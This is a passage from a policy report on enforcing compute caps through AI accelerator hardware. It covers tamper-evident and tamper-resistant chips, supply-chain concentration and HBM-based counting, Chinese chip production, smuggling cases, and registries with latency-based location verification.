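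Ansari finds it somewhat reassuring that physical attacks are hard to scale. Even a state would struggle to edit the circuits of thousands of chips. A laboratory that needed a day for each chip would take 27 years to unlock 10,000.

The difficulty of removing a limit is reassuring only if the attack stays slow. The first success may take years of research, but later ones can repeat the same steps. If removing a limit took 15 minutes per server, as long as the TEE.fail attack takes, and each server held eight accelerators, ten technicians working eight hours a day could unlock 100,000 accelerators in about 39 days. No accelerator on sale has a compute cap to remove, so the real time is unknown.

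Some attacks only have to succeed once, because a software flaw affects every chip that runs the same code. In February 2025, Google disclosed that AMD's processors used an insecure method to check the signature on their microcode, the low-level instructions that control a processor. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, this meant the processors could load malicious microcode. Manufacturers usually fix such flaws with an update, but an owner trying to escape a compute cap would have a reason not to install it.

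A leaked signing key can be even worse, because a thief with the manufacturer's firmware key could sign a version without the limit, and every chip that trusted the key would accept it. Stealing a key that identifies only one chip does less damage, because Nvidia's system can reject certificates it has revoked, but someone has to notice the theft first. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* suggests that the United States could also get a manufacturer's keys by secretly ordering the company to hand them over, though the paper calls this speculative.

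A compromise at the factory would also affect every chip in a production run. Inspectors could not find it by comparing the chips with one another, because all would have the same defect. They would have to take some chips apart and check them against a trusted copy of the design.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest using several different designs and planning for them to become obsolete, so that one successful attack works on only part of the world's stock of chips and for a limited time. Using several designs would also mean more work for manufacturers and inspectors. It would not help much where an owner needs to disable the limits on only a few chips, for example to join two pods that are supposed to stay separate.

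### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident?

If no chip can resist every attack, designers need to decide what should happen when someone tampers with one. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) distinguishes tamper-evident hardware, which shows an inspector that someone has interfered with it, from tamper-responsive hardware, which erases its secrets or destroys itself. Some commercial security modules already use such methods, but an accelerator is harder to enclose because it gives off far more heat and exchanges far more data. The paper lists affordable protection for accelerators as an unsolved problem.

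O'Gara and colleagues warn that the points where components join may be easier to attack than the components themselves. An accelerator combines a processor and memory in one package, and an attacker who could not break into either might still be able to separate and reassemble them. The researchers recommend several kinds of sensor that check one another, so that disabling one triggers the others.

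Early supporters of guarantee processors wanted chips that would enforce the rules without inspectors. Such chips would have to be very nearly tamper-proof. Ansari proposes a lower standard, based on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors are likely to detect a country diverting nuclear material but cannot physically prevent it. CNAS similarly argues that an enclosure that can be opened can still deter tampering if opening it is expensive or likely to destroy the chip.

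Tamper-evident hardware works well if the owner has to break many chips and inspectors can look at them. Suppose an owner has tampered with 1,000 of 100,000 chips. If inspectors examine *n* chips at random, the chance that they find at least one broken seal is:

chance of detection = 1 − 0.99^*n*

If 1 per cent of chips have been tampered with, inspectors who examine 300 at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If the seals revealed only half of all tampering, examining 600 would give the same chance, so the seals don't have to be perfect.

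Random checks work much less well if the owner needs to tamper with only ten chips, because a sample of 300 would have a 3 per cent chance of including one of them. Inspectors would have to examine every component in a critical position, such as the chips at the edge of a pod and the processors that sign reports.

Inspectors may also discover broken seals too late. Monthly visits would probably expose tampering before 100,000 H100s reached a cap of 10^27 FLOP, but not before they reached a cap of 10^25. Under the lower cap, each chip's limits would have to withstand tampering at least until the next visit.

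Tamper-evident seals work only if someone inspects the chip, and inspectors may never see a smuggled one. Only a chip that resists attack or disables itself can enforce limits in that case. Tamper-evident hardware is therefore a reasonable standard for countries that admit inspectors, but chips that might be smuggled need stronger protection.

### Could someone else disable the chips?

A limit that owners cannot remove also creates a danger for them. As more hospitals, banks and power companies come to depend on AI, a criminal or a hostile state that gained control of the mechanism could shut down their chips or demand payment to leave them running. CNAS cites the Clipper chip as a warning. The US National Security Agency promoted this encryption chip in the 1990s as a security measure, but it had a back door for government officials and serious vulnerabilities.

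The danger depends on the design. If chips obeyed a remote "off" command, anyone who stole the key could send one. A stolen key for usage licences could unlock chips but not stop them. To stop them, an attacker would have to block new licences, perhaps by attacking the authority's servers or threatening its staff. Owners would then have until their current licences ran out to respond. CNAS does not recommend a power to shut chips down at will, and stresses that licensing does not require one.

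Issuing licences further in advance would give honest owners more protection but would also help anyone planning to break the cap. With 30 days of licences in reserve, 100,000 H100s could perform about 10^26 FLOP after the authority refused to issue any more.

An attack through firmware updates would be more direct. Under Petrie and Aarne's design, owners would have to install every required update before they could use a new licence. An attacker who controlled the signing process could send an update that disabled the chips. The authority could reduce this risk by testing each update on a few machines first and letting outsiders review it, but this would delay urgent security fixes.

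A false alarm in tamper-responsive hardware might destroy an accelerator worth about $30,000, and a saboteur inside a data centre could set off the sensors deliberately. A chip that erased its keys instead of destroying itself would be safer, because the manufacturer might be able to restore it.

The main proposed safeguard is to require several parties to approve each licence, so that no single government or hacked server controls the chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests enforcing this rule cryptographically. If five parties all had to agree, any one of them could stop every chip by refusing. If three of the five were enough, an attacker would need to control three either to block licences or to issue them improperly. Ansari notes that nobody has built a prototype of this shared control for training runs, and that designers have not settled what should happen when one party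 fails to respond.

### What can be done about chips already sold?

Regulators can change the firmware on chips that have left the factory or add external equipment, but they cannot add circuits. O'Gara and colleagues think firmware or driver updates might be enough for some mechanisms. Each H100, for example, already contains a unique private key, and Nvidia says it destroys all other copies during manufacture. A licence system could use that key to identify the chip.

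The first difficulty is getting owners to install the update. The RTX 3060's first driver already included its limiter, so no unlimited driver existed until Nvidia released one by mistake. A compute cap for the H100 would have to come in a firmware update, and owners already have the earlier, unlimited firmware. A chip that never receives the update will still accept the old version. Nvidia's recent chips can block a return to earlier firmware after an update, but CNAS doubts that this protection would withstand an attacker with physical access.

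Regulators might therefore have to send inspectors to watch the installation, or require an attestation from each chip afterwards. Nvidia could help by refusing to support or repair chips without the update. Most companies would probably comply, but somebody with smuggled chips is unlikely to send them to Nvidia for repair.

A regulator who used the H100's performance counters to measure the chips' work would also want confidential computing switched on to protect the attestation. But Nertney explains that the chip disables those counters in its full confidential mode, because they could reveal information about what a customer is running. Nvidia would have to find a way for the firmware to report a signed total without exposing the detailed readings.

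New firmware also cannot add tamper sensors, but inspectors could seal whole servers, monitor them with cameras and attach a guarantee processor to the network card, as Petrie and Aarne suggest. These measures could work reasonably well in cooperative companies' data centres. If an owner refuses both the update and the inspectors, regulators can only try to find and seize the chips, or wait until they are obsolete.

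## How concentrated is the chip supply chain, and what can be verified through it?

New accelerators are easier to bring under a cap than old ones because nearly all of them pass through the same few factories before anyone can use them. A regulator would also have time to count each one. Epoch AI estimates that a foundry finishes the processor about ten weeks before the buyer receives the complete accelerator, and that joining the processor to its memory begins about eight weeks before delivery.

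### How an accelerator is made

Companies such as Nvidia design chips and send the designs to a foundry, which manufactures chips for other companies. The foundry uses light to print the circuits, layer by layer, onto a disc of silicon called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into dozens of processors. Printing the finest circuits requires extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines, and they depend on mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can make precisely enough, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*.

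An AI processor needs data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so manufacturers place stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), beside it. They join the processor and stacks into one accelerator through advanced packaging. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, uses a process it calls CoWoS, which sets them side by side on a thin layer of silicon that carries thousands of fine wires. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators combine two large pieces of processor silicon with eight stacks of HBM. Other companies then build the accelerators into servers.

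| Step | Main companies | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | A handful of large designers, with Nvidia far ahead |
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | One supplier |
| Advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90 per cent of world capacity |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Three suppliers, plus a small Chinese output |
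| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Virtually all high-end accelerators |
| Server assembly | Dell, Supermicro and many others | Low |

TSMC's 90 per cent share is an analysts' estimate, and Epoch AI gives a range of 85 to 95 per cent. The chain's output is growing very quickly. By Epoch AI's count, the accelerators that the leading designers sold in 2025 had the computing power of more than 10 million H100s, about half of all the computing power they had sold since 2022.

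Packaging was the tightest constraint on AI chip production at the start of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC then nearly doubled its packaging capacity within a year, and memory became the tighter constraint. All three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had sold out, and some customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

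### More designers, the same factories

Nvidia has more competitors than it did when Aguirre first proposed a cap in 2023. Epoch AI found that Google owned more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly because of its own TPUs. Amazon shipped about 1.1 million of its Trainium2 chips that year. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own accelerators, though most were probably much weaker than an H100.

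These competitors have not yet reduced Nvidia's share of memory or packaging. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 46 per cent of the world's HBM by value in 2024 and 69 per cent in 2025. Its newer chips carry much more memory, and American export controls had pushed Chinese buyers out of the market. Nvidia's share of TSMC's packaging also rose from 53 to 59 per cent.

More chip designers would make it harder to require security features, because each would have to redesign its own chips. A security block that works in an Nvidia GPU would not fit a Google TPU without new engineering. Counting chips would be less affected, since Google, Amazon and AMD use the same foundry as Nvidia and the same three memory makers.

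Packaging may be the next step in the supply chain to become less concentrated. According to Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026), Intel is offering its EMIB technology as an alternative to CoWoS, whose cost and limited capacity have left room for a competitor. If Intel succeeds, a regulator would have to monitor a second large packaging company, which would be manageable, especially for an American regulator.

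The buyers are concentrated as well. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Most new accelerators therefore go to companies that a regulator can easily find.

### What a regulator gains

A government could forbid TSMC from packaging any accelerator whose design lacks an approved security module. It could also require manufacturers to register every accelerator and report where they send it.

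Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough, for now, to bring all new chips under supervision. Inspectors would follow each chip from the foundry through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre, and governments would halt production at any factory that refused to take part. Today, a plant that can make frontier accelerators is too large and complex to build in secret. A much lower cap would weaken this protection, because simpler factories could make chips good enough to break the cap.

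A government can put a checkpoint between the factory and the customer, as a recent American rule shows. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The chips could not go directly from Taiwan to China, but had to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States first so that the government could charge a 25 per cent tariff (Tang and Tran, 2026, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*). Inspectors could use such a stop to record serial numbers or check that a chip's firmware was genuine.

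### Checking the count against the memory supply

A registry lists only the chips that manufacturers declare. A regulator could look for undeclared chips by comparing the registry with the supply of a part that accelerators need.

Tracking processor wafers is a poor way to detect secret production of AI accelerators. Accelerators from the four big American designers used only 10 to 12 per cent of the world's advanced processor wafers in 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Apple alone probably used more of the newest kind than all four together. Someone could secretly make a tenth of the world's accelerators with about 1 per cent of these wafers, and their diversion would be hard to notice among the wafers for phones and laptops. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is much better to track because it goes almost entirely into AI chips.

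The calculation sets an upper limit on the number of accelerators:

maximum accelerators = HBM stacks shipped × packaging yield ÷ stacks per accelerator

The packaging yield is the share of accelerators that survive packaging. When packaging fails, the manufacturer has to throw away the memory too. Suppose the memory makers ship 40 million stacks in a year, the yield is 95 per cent, and every accelerator uses eight stacks. Manufacturers could then make at most 4.75 million accelerators. If the registry lists 4.5 million, about 2.1 million stacks are unaccounted for, enough for another 250,000 accelerators.

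The missing stacks might be in a warehouse. In January 2026 Nvidia reported $3.8 billion of raw materials. On Epoch AI's middle assumptions, about $1.4 billion of that would have been HBM for accelerators. At $15 a gigabyte and 36 gigabytes a stack, that is roughly 2.6 million stacks, more than the gap in the example. Inspectors would have to count this inventory at the beginning and end of each period, and weigh or count the scrap from failed packages. They would also have to allow for the roughly eight weeks between packaging and sale, or chips still on the production line would look missing.

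If the stacks were in neither the warehouse nor the scrap, the regulator would know that somebody had probably diverted them, but not who had them or what they had built with them. The number of hidden accelerators would also be uncertain. The same 2.1 million stacks could supply 500,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, which use four stacks each.

#### How small a gap would matter

Whether the method is precise enough depends on the cap. In the example, an unexplained gap of 1 per cent is 400,000 stacks, enough for nearly 50,000 Blackwell accelerators. Together, those accelerators have about as much computing power as 100,000 H100s and could reach Aguirre's limit in about 290 days. To enforce that limit, the regulator would need to account for all but a small fraction of 1 per cent of the world's HBM, or rely on other methods to find a cluster of that size.

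Counting memory stacks would do little to enforce MIRI's limits directly. Sixteen H100-equivalents are about seven Blackwells, which need 56 stacks out of 40 million. Enforcement would have to rely mainly on tracking individual chips, with the memory count as a check against large-scale cheating.

#### A real discrepancy

Analysts have already used public information to detect a large diversion of this kind. When Epoch AI compared the HBM supply with the needs of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, it could not account for 36 per cent of the supply in the last quarter of 2024, worth about $2.65 billion. Chinese companies were probably stockpiling memory before American controls took effect at the end of December. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China that month. Before packaging losses, that would be enough for about 875,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators, which use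 eight stacks each. The unexplained share fell to 15 per cent in the next quarter.

This is encouraging evidence for the method, but the diversion was enormous, and because the sales were legal, nobody had a strong reason to falsify records. Epoch AI's figures also came out more than a year later, while a regulator would need them within weeks.

Public data is also too imprecise for enforcement. In most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the highest plausible figure is about twice the lowest. Even for Nvidia, which has the best disclosures, Epoch AI's model gave 2.54 million Blackwell accelerators sold by October 2025, while Nvidia's chief executive put the number at 3 million, a difference of 460,000. Regulators would need the factories' own production records and the right to inspect them.

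An HBM count would also miss chips that use other memory. Huawei's Ascend 950PR appears to use a slower, more common type, and Huawei plans to ship 750,000 of them in 2026. The slower memory makes the 950PR less useful for some work, but Huawei designed it for reading prompts, a stage of inference that depends more on computing speed than on memory speed.

### Why few makers do not guarantee an enforceable cap

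Control over factories does not extend to chips already sold. At the end of 2025, those chips had about as much computing power as 20 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce the equivalent of another 23 million in 2026.

The factories are also in several countries. A cap enforced through the supply chain would need cooperation from Taiwan for processors and packaging, South Korea for memory, and the Netherlands for lithography. The United States has most of the designers, one of the memory makers and several of the largest toolmakers. Japan makes chipmaking tools and many of their components.

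Taiwan could provide a nearly complete count of frontier accelerators on its own, because nearly all of them pass through TSMC's packaging plants. But stopping other companies from building a separate supply chain takes all five governments, as the 2024 stockpile shows. Washington could restrict Nvidia's sales to China, but until it also restricted HBM, Samsung could supply the part that Huawei most needed.

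The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would ban selling certain chipmaking machines to leading Chinese companies and repairing machines they already have. It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt similar rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. A government that resents being pressured over exports to China might be less willing to help enforce limits on its own companies.

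The most serious gap is that China can make accelerators without TSMC or EUV machines, and nobody outside China can require those chips to include security features.

### China's own accelerators

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and SMIC, the country's largest foundry, makes many of them. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines. It uses an older technology, deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, and prints the finest layers in several passes. This is slower and produces more faulty chips, but it works. By Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei and Nvidia compare as follows:

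| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Combined power in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak 4-bit speed (Ascend 950 and B300) | 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 13.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s |
| Million transistors per square millimetre, leading process in 2026 | 113 | 224 |

Huawei's total is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 per cent at the top of Epoch AI's range. In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, expected Huawei's output to be about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, even on assumptions generous to Huawei. The share falls because Nvidia is growing faster. Huawei's closest domestic competitor, Cambricon, is much smaller. It sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025, each equivalent to roughly a quarter of an H100, and aimed to make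 500,000 AI chips in 2026.

#### Memory is the main bottleneck

China can probably make many more processors than it can equip with memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated in September 2025 that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that making millions of Ascend processors a month would take at most 20,000 of them. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to Epoch AI, about 430,000 of the accelerators Huawei makes in 2026 will use HBM that it stockpiled or smuggled from abroad, and it should exhaust that stockpile this year. Only about 240,000 will use Chinese HBM.

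CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But it also expects Nvidia's chips to do nine times as much computing per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's by then, up from nearly three times. Multiplied together, the two 2028 figures imply that Huawei would produce about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia if it used only Chinese memory. If it also smuggled in ten times that amount of memory, it would reach about 11 per cent.

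Some analysts think China is closer. The consultancy Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts Chinese HBM one generation behind the leaders, while Epoch AI puts it two behind. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, found SMIC's newest process good enough for a phone but expected too many faults in large data-centre chips. Epoch AI believes Huawei's Ascend 950 uses that process. These views can both be true, because Huawei cut the chip's processor dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres each, and smaller dies are less likely to contain a fault.

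Huawei's own actions also suggest a shortage. It recently raised the price of the Ascend 950DT, the version with the fastest memory, by 60 per cent and blamed a lack of components (The Straits Times, 2026, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*). In September it brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months while admitting that supply could not meet demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

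#### A small share can still break a cap

A 4 per cent share is much less reassuring to someone enforcing a cap than it may be to Americans who want to stay ahead of China, because violating the cap takes a fixed amount of computing power, regardless of how much everyone else has.

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a single data centre in Inner Mongolia, The Straits Times reports. Each performs about half as many operations per second as an H100. If they worked as efficiently as H100s in training, they could reach 10^27 FLOP in about a year, 10^25 in under four days and 10^24 in about nine hours. In practice they would take longer, because Huawei's software is less mature. DeepSeek intends to use them for running models and still trains mainly on Nvidia chips. But even at half the H100's efficiency, the site could exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than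 a day, and no rule imposed on TSMC would prevent it.

Huawei is also looking for customers in Malaysia and Egypt. If it begins exporting in large numbers, other countries could buy accelerators without the required features too.

China's participation would solve much of this problem. Its supply chain also depends on a few companies, mainly Huawei, SMIC and CXMT, so inspectors could count its accelerators in the same way as TSMC's, but only if the Chinese government gave them access.

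### How long will the concentration last?

The concentration of the chip supply chain depends heavily on lithography, and China is trying to replace both kinds of ASML machine, DUV and EUV. A state-owned company in Shanghai planned to make about five advanced DUV machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware, while ASML installs about 130 a year. An earlier Chinese design resembled a machine that ASML first sold in 2008, and the new ones still need parts from Japan. The new machines would protect China from a ban on sales or repairs of ASML's equipment, but they would not give it better chips than SMIC already makes with that equipment.

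China's EUV programme could matter more. Engineers in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025 that produces EUV light, but by summer 2026 it had not printed a wafer. One research group working on a light source had reached about 100 watts, a sixth of the power of ASML's production machines. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people familiar with the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Making accelerators in large numbers would take longer.

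Huawei hopes to avoid needing EUV by stacking layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Fortune (2026) noted that success would overturn the industry's belief that nobody can mass-produce the most advanced chips without EUV. The first Ascend chip to use LogicFolding is due in 2030, and Nvidia plans to stack its own circuits in 2028. Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

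The supply chain may be much less concentrated by the time secure hardware is ready, since even a programme started now would not finish before mid-2032 on the estimates given earlier. Ansari likewise warns that development and deployment could take about as long as the concentration lasts. Secure hardware could still arrive while some concentration remains, because even a working Chinese EUV machine in 2030 would not immediately let China produce chips on TSMC's scale.

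Governments could count accelerators at the factory without new chip designs, so they could begin while TSMC and the three HBM makers still dominate supply. This is a good reason to start with a registry and inspections instead of waiting for a perfect security module.

### Do export controls speed up China's independence?

One objection to any chip controls is that they encourage China to make its own chips. Tang and Tran, of the Institute for Security and Technology, argue that each new layer of monitoring or conditions can shorten how long American companies have influence over Chinese AI. A buyer who worries that a foreign chip might report how it is used, or stop working, has a reason to accept a slower domestic one.

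Restrictions appear to have helped Chinese manufacturers find customers. Cambricon's revenue grew more than fivefold in 2025, the year the United States banned sales of Nvidia's H20, and Epoch AI thinks the ban probably increased demand for Cambricon's chips. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Chinese toolmakers' share of Chinese factories' equipment purchases also rose from about 10 per cent to 35 per cent in three years, although it was only 18 per cent for lithography.

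One counterargument is that more demand does not help Huawei much if it cannot make the chips. The Council on Foreign Relations credits controls on manufacturing equipment with keeping SMIC at an older generation of technology. Controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) have had a similar effect, since memory now limits Huawei's production.

China also seems determined to become independent of foreign chips whatever the United States does. When the United States allowed sales of the H200, the Chinese government reportedly made some companies buy domestic chips as well, in a ratio of 70 to 30, and warned others not to buy foreign chips unless they had to. Tang and Tran themselves conclude that the sales did not appear to change China's plans. If relaxing the controls did not slow China's drive for independence, the controls are probably not its main cause.

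A ban on exporting finished accelerators pushes Chinese buyers toward Huawei, while a ban on exporting lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many chips Huawei can make. Compute limits built into exported chips would work more like the ban on accelerators, because they would make Nvidia's products less attractive to Chinese buyers without making Huawei's harder to produce. To make such limits last, a government would therefore also need to keep its controls on chipmaking tools and memory, unless China agreed to put the same limits in its own chips.

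## Can regulators know where chips go after they are sold?

A regulator who counts accelerators at the factory knows how many exist, but not who has them a year later. American export controls are the best evidence on whether a government can track them. Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep its most advanced chips out of China, but smugglers have repeatedly got them in.

Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner, in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), that chip designers often don't sell to the final user. A chip may first pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale is an opportunity for diversion, the movement of chips to a user or country not authorised to have them. Factories outside the United States make most of these chips, so the chips may never enter a place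 where American police could stop them.

### How many chips reach China?

CNAS (2023) forecast that smugglers could bring thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year into China if they tried. Its analysts examined how smugglers might buy chips in other countries and carry them in, and how closely officials and exporters checked. They thought smuggling should ideally be limited to tens or hundreds of chips a year, far fewer than one AI laboratory needs.

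Later estimates are much higher. In June 2025, CNAS published an estimate for 2024 that ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a middle value of 140,000. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 combined.

The ranges are wide because researchers have to guess how much smuggling has gone undetected. Court cases and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and the chips in those schemes set a minimum for the total. CNAS and Epoch AI built statistical models from these known cases to estimate the total itself. The true figure is twice the known one if half of all smuggling is still hidden, and ten times the known one if 90 per cent is.

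If the estimate of 450,000 is right and each chip is as fast as an H100, the smuggled chips would equal about 2 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A government that wants to stay ahead of China may be able to tolerate smuggling on that scale. It would be serious for a government enforcing a compute cap, because the same chips in one data centre could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 64 days. In practice the chips are scattered among many buyers, which protects a cap at that level but not MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 of them could reach in a month.

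*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company filings to trace purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips. Kondi concludes that restricted Nvidia chips "likely" reached Chinese users through these routes, though this is weaker evidence than tracking a particular chip to its destination. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, also went to Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

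A buyer may even deceive the factory. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an allegation that Huawei used front companies to buy more than 2 million chips from TSMC. If the allegation is true, a checkpoint at TSMC works only when TSMC knows whose chips it is making.

### Charges, guilty pleas and an admission

In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two other people with conspiring to divert servers containing restricted chips to China. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, that at least $510 million worth went on to China within a few weeks in spring 2025, and that members of the scheme set up thousands of dummy servers to fool auditors. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself.

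In a Texas case, the company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in 2025 to smuggling, in a scheme that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

If the Super Micro allegations are true, and the chips cost about as much as those in the Russian deal, the $510 million covered roughly 13,600 accelerators. That many H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about two days. Dummy servers could also defeat inspections under a cap if inspectors only counted machines. Inspectors would have detected the dummies if they had each chip sign a random number with its private key, because an empty box has no key.

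On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China. He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) contrasts the testimony with his denial in May 2025. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang maintained Nvidia had complied with the export rules, and that a Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. Congress's continuing investigation covers Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, among other matters. Huang's testimony leaves little doubt that smuggling happens, but it does little to show whether the number of chips smuggled each year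 is closer to 10,000 or several hundred thousand.

During this smuggling, the government had almost no way to find a chip after it was sold. BIS, the American export-control agency, relies on trade data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and occasional checks abroad. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) recounts an August 2025 Reuters report that officials had hidden tracking devices in some high-risk shipments. A device in the packaging can't locate the chips after they are unpacked.

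The record therefore shows how poorly weak enforcement works. It provides less evidence about how well a system designed to track every chip would work, since nobody has tried one yet.

### A registry of chips

The simplest such system is a registry. When a chip leaves the factory, the manufacturer records its serial number, its public key and its first buyer. Every later owner has to report a sale, a move to another building or the chip's destruction. The regulator can then pick any chip in the registry and ask its current owner to present it for inspection.

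A registry also makes investigations easier. If police find a smuggled server, they can look up its chips and start with whoever last claimed to have them. Today they may have to use invoices to trace the chips through four or five companies.

The registry depends on honest reports, and somebody who plans to divert chips will file false ones. Accelerators break regularly, so an owner could report working chips as scrap and sell them. If 2,000 of an owner's 100,000 chips normally failed each year, another 200 false reports might not attract attention. The regulator could require owners to hand over broken chips before it removes them from the registry. A fake sale is harder to catch, because the buyer named in the report may be a shell company with an office and no data centre.

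Inspectors could visit the listed addresses, but there are millions of chips, so researchers have looked for a way to check a chip's location remotely.

### How a reply reveals a chip's location

Satellite navigation is an unreliable way to locate chips, because its signals are weak inside a data centre and an owner can imitate them with a transmitter. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended measuring how long a chip takes to reply to a message instead, because this is much harder to fake.

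The method uses a "landmark", a trusted server at a known place:

1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the chip's public key in the registry.

No signal travels faster than light. If the round trip takes time *t* and the speed of light is *c*, the distance between the landmark and the chip is at most:

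maximum distance = *c* × *t* ÷ 2

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if a chip's reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, and the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Light moves about a third more slowly in ordinary glass fibre, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. Real cables also take detours, so the chip is usually even closer. The 1,500 km limit is the safe one for a regulator to use, because a cheating owner might use radio links, which are faster than fibre.

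The table applies this to a landmark in Singapore. The nearest part of Hainan, the large island off China's southern coast, is almost 2,000 km away.

| Round trip | Farthest possible distance | Farthest through fibre | Could the chip be in Hainan or mainland China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km | No |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km | No |
| 30 milliseconds | 4,500 km | 3,000 km | Yes |
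| 100 milliseconds | 15,000 km | 10,000 km | Yes |

#### Delay

A busy network, a long cable route or a slow signature can only delay a chip's reply. These delays can't make a distant chip look close, but they can make it hard to confirm that a nearby chip is nearby. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the chip's maximum possible distance. If a chip takes 30 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore, it could be in Singapore or as far away as Beijing.

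The landmark can repeat the test many times and use the fastest reply, since one quick reply is enough to prove the chip was near at that moment. Several landmarks can narrow the area further. In *The Chip Security Act*, supporters of the method at the CAIS Action Fund put its accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km).

The accuracy needed depends on where the chip is supposed to be. Singapore is an easy case because it is far from China. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to reply to a landmark in the same city in less than a millisecond to prove that it had not been moved into China. Landmarks would have to be close to the data centres, and the chip would have to sign its replies very quickly.

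#### Relaying

A smuggler cannot disguise the location of a chip in Shenzhen by leaving a small computer in Singapore to forward the landmark's message to it, because the trip to Shenzhen and back adds to the measured response time. The computer cannot answer by itself without the chip's private key, and it cannot reuse an old answer because each message contains a new random number.

The defence fails if the smuggler extracts the key, as TEE.fail did with an Intel processor. A cheap machine in Singapore could then sign for the chip indefinitely. The smuggler would have to repeat the extraction for each chip whose location they wanted to fake, unless one flaw exposed all the keys.

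#### Disconnection

The easiest way for a chip's owner to avoid the test is to keep the chip from responding. A training cluster can work without an outside connection, so a smuggled chip in a private data centre doesn't need to contact a landmark. The regulator would learn that the chip had stopped responding and where it last replied, but not where it went.

A chip's failure to respond is still useful information. If 5,000 chips registered to one reseller stopped responding in the same week, BIS would know to visit that reseller. But honest owners also switch off machines, keep spares in storage and run sensitive work on isolated networks, so BIS would have to follow up many harmless cases along with the suspicious ones.

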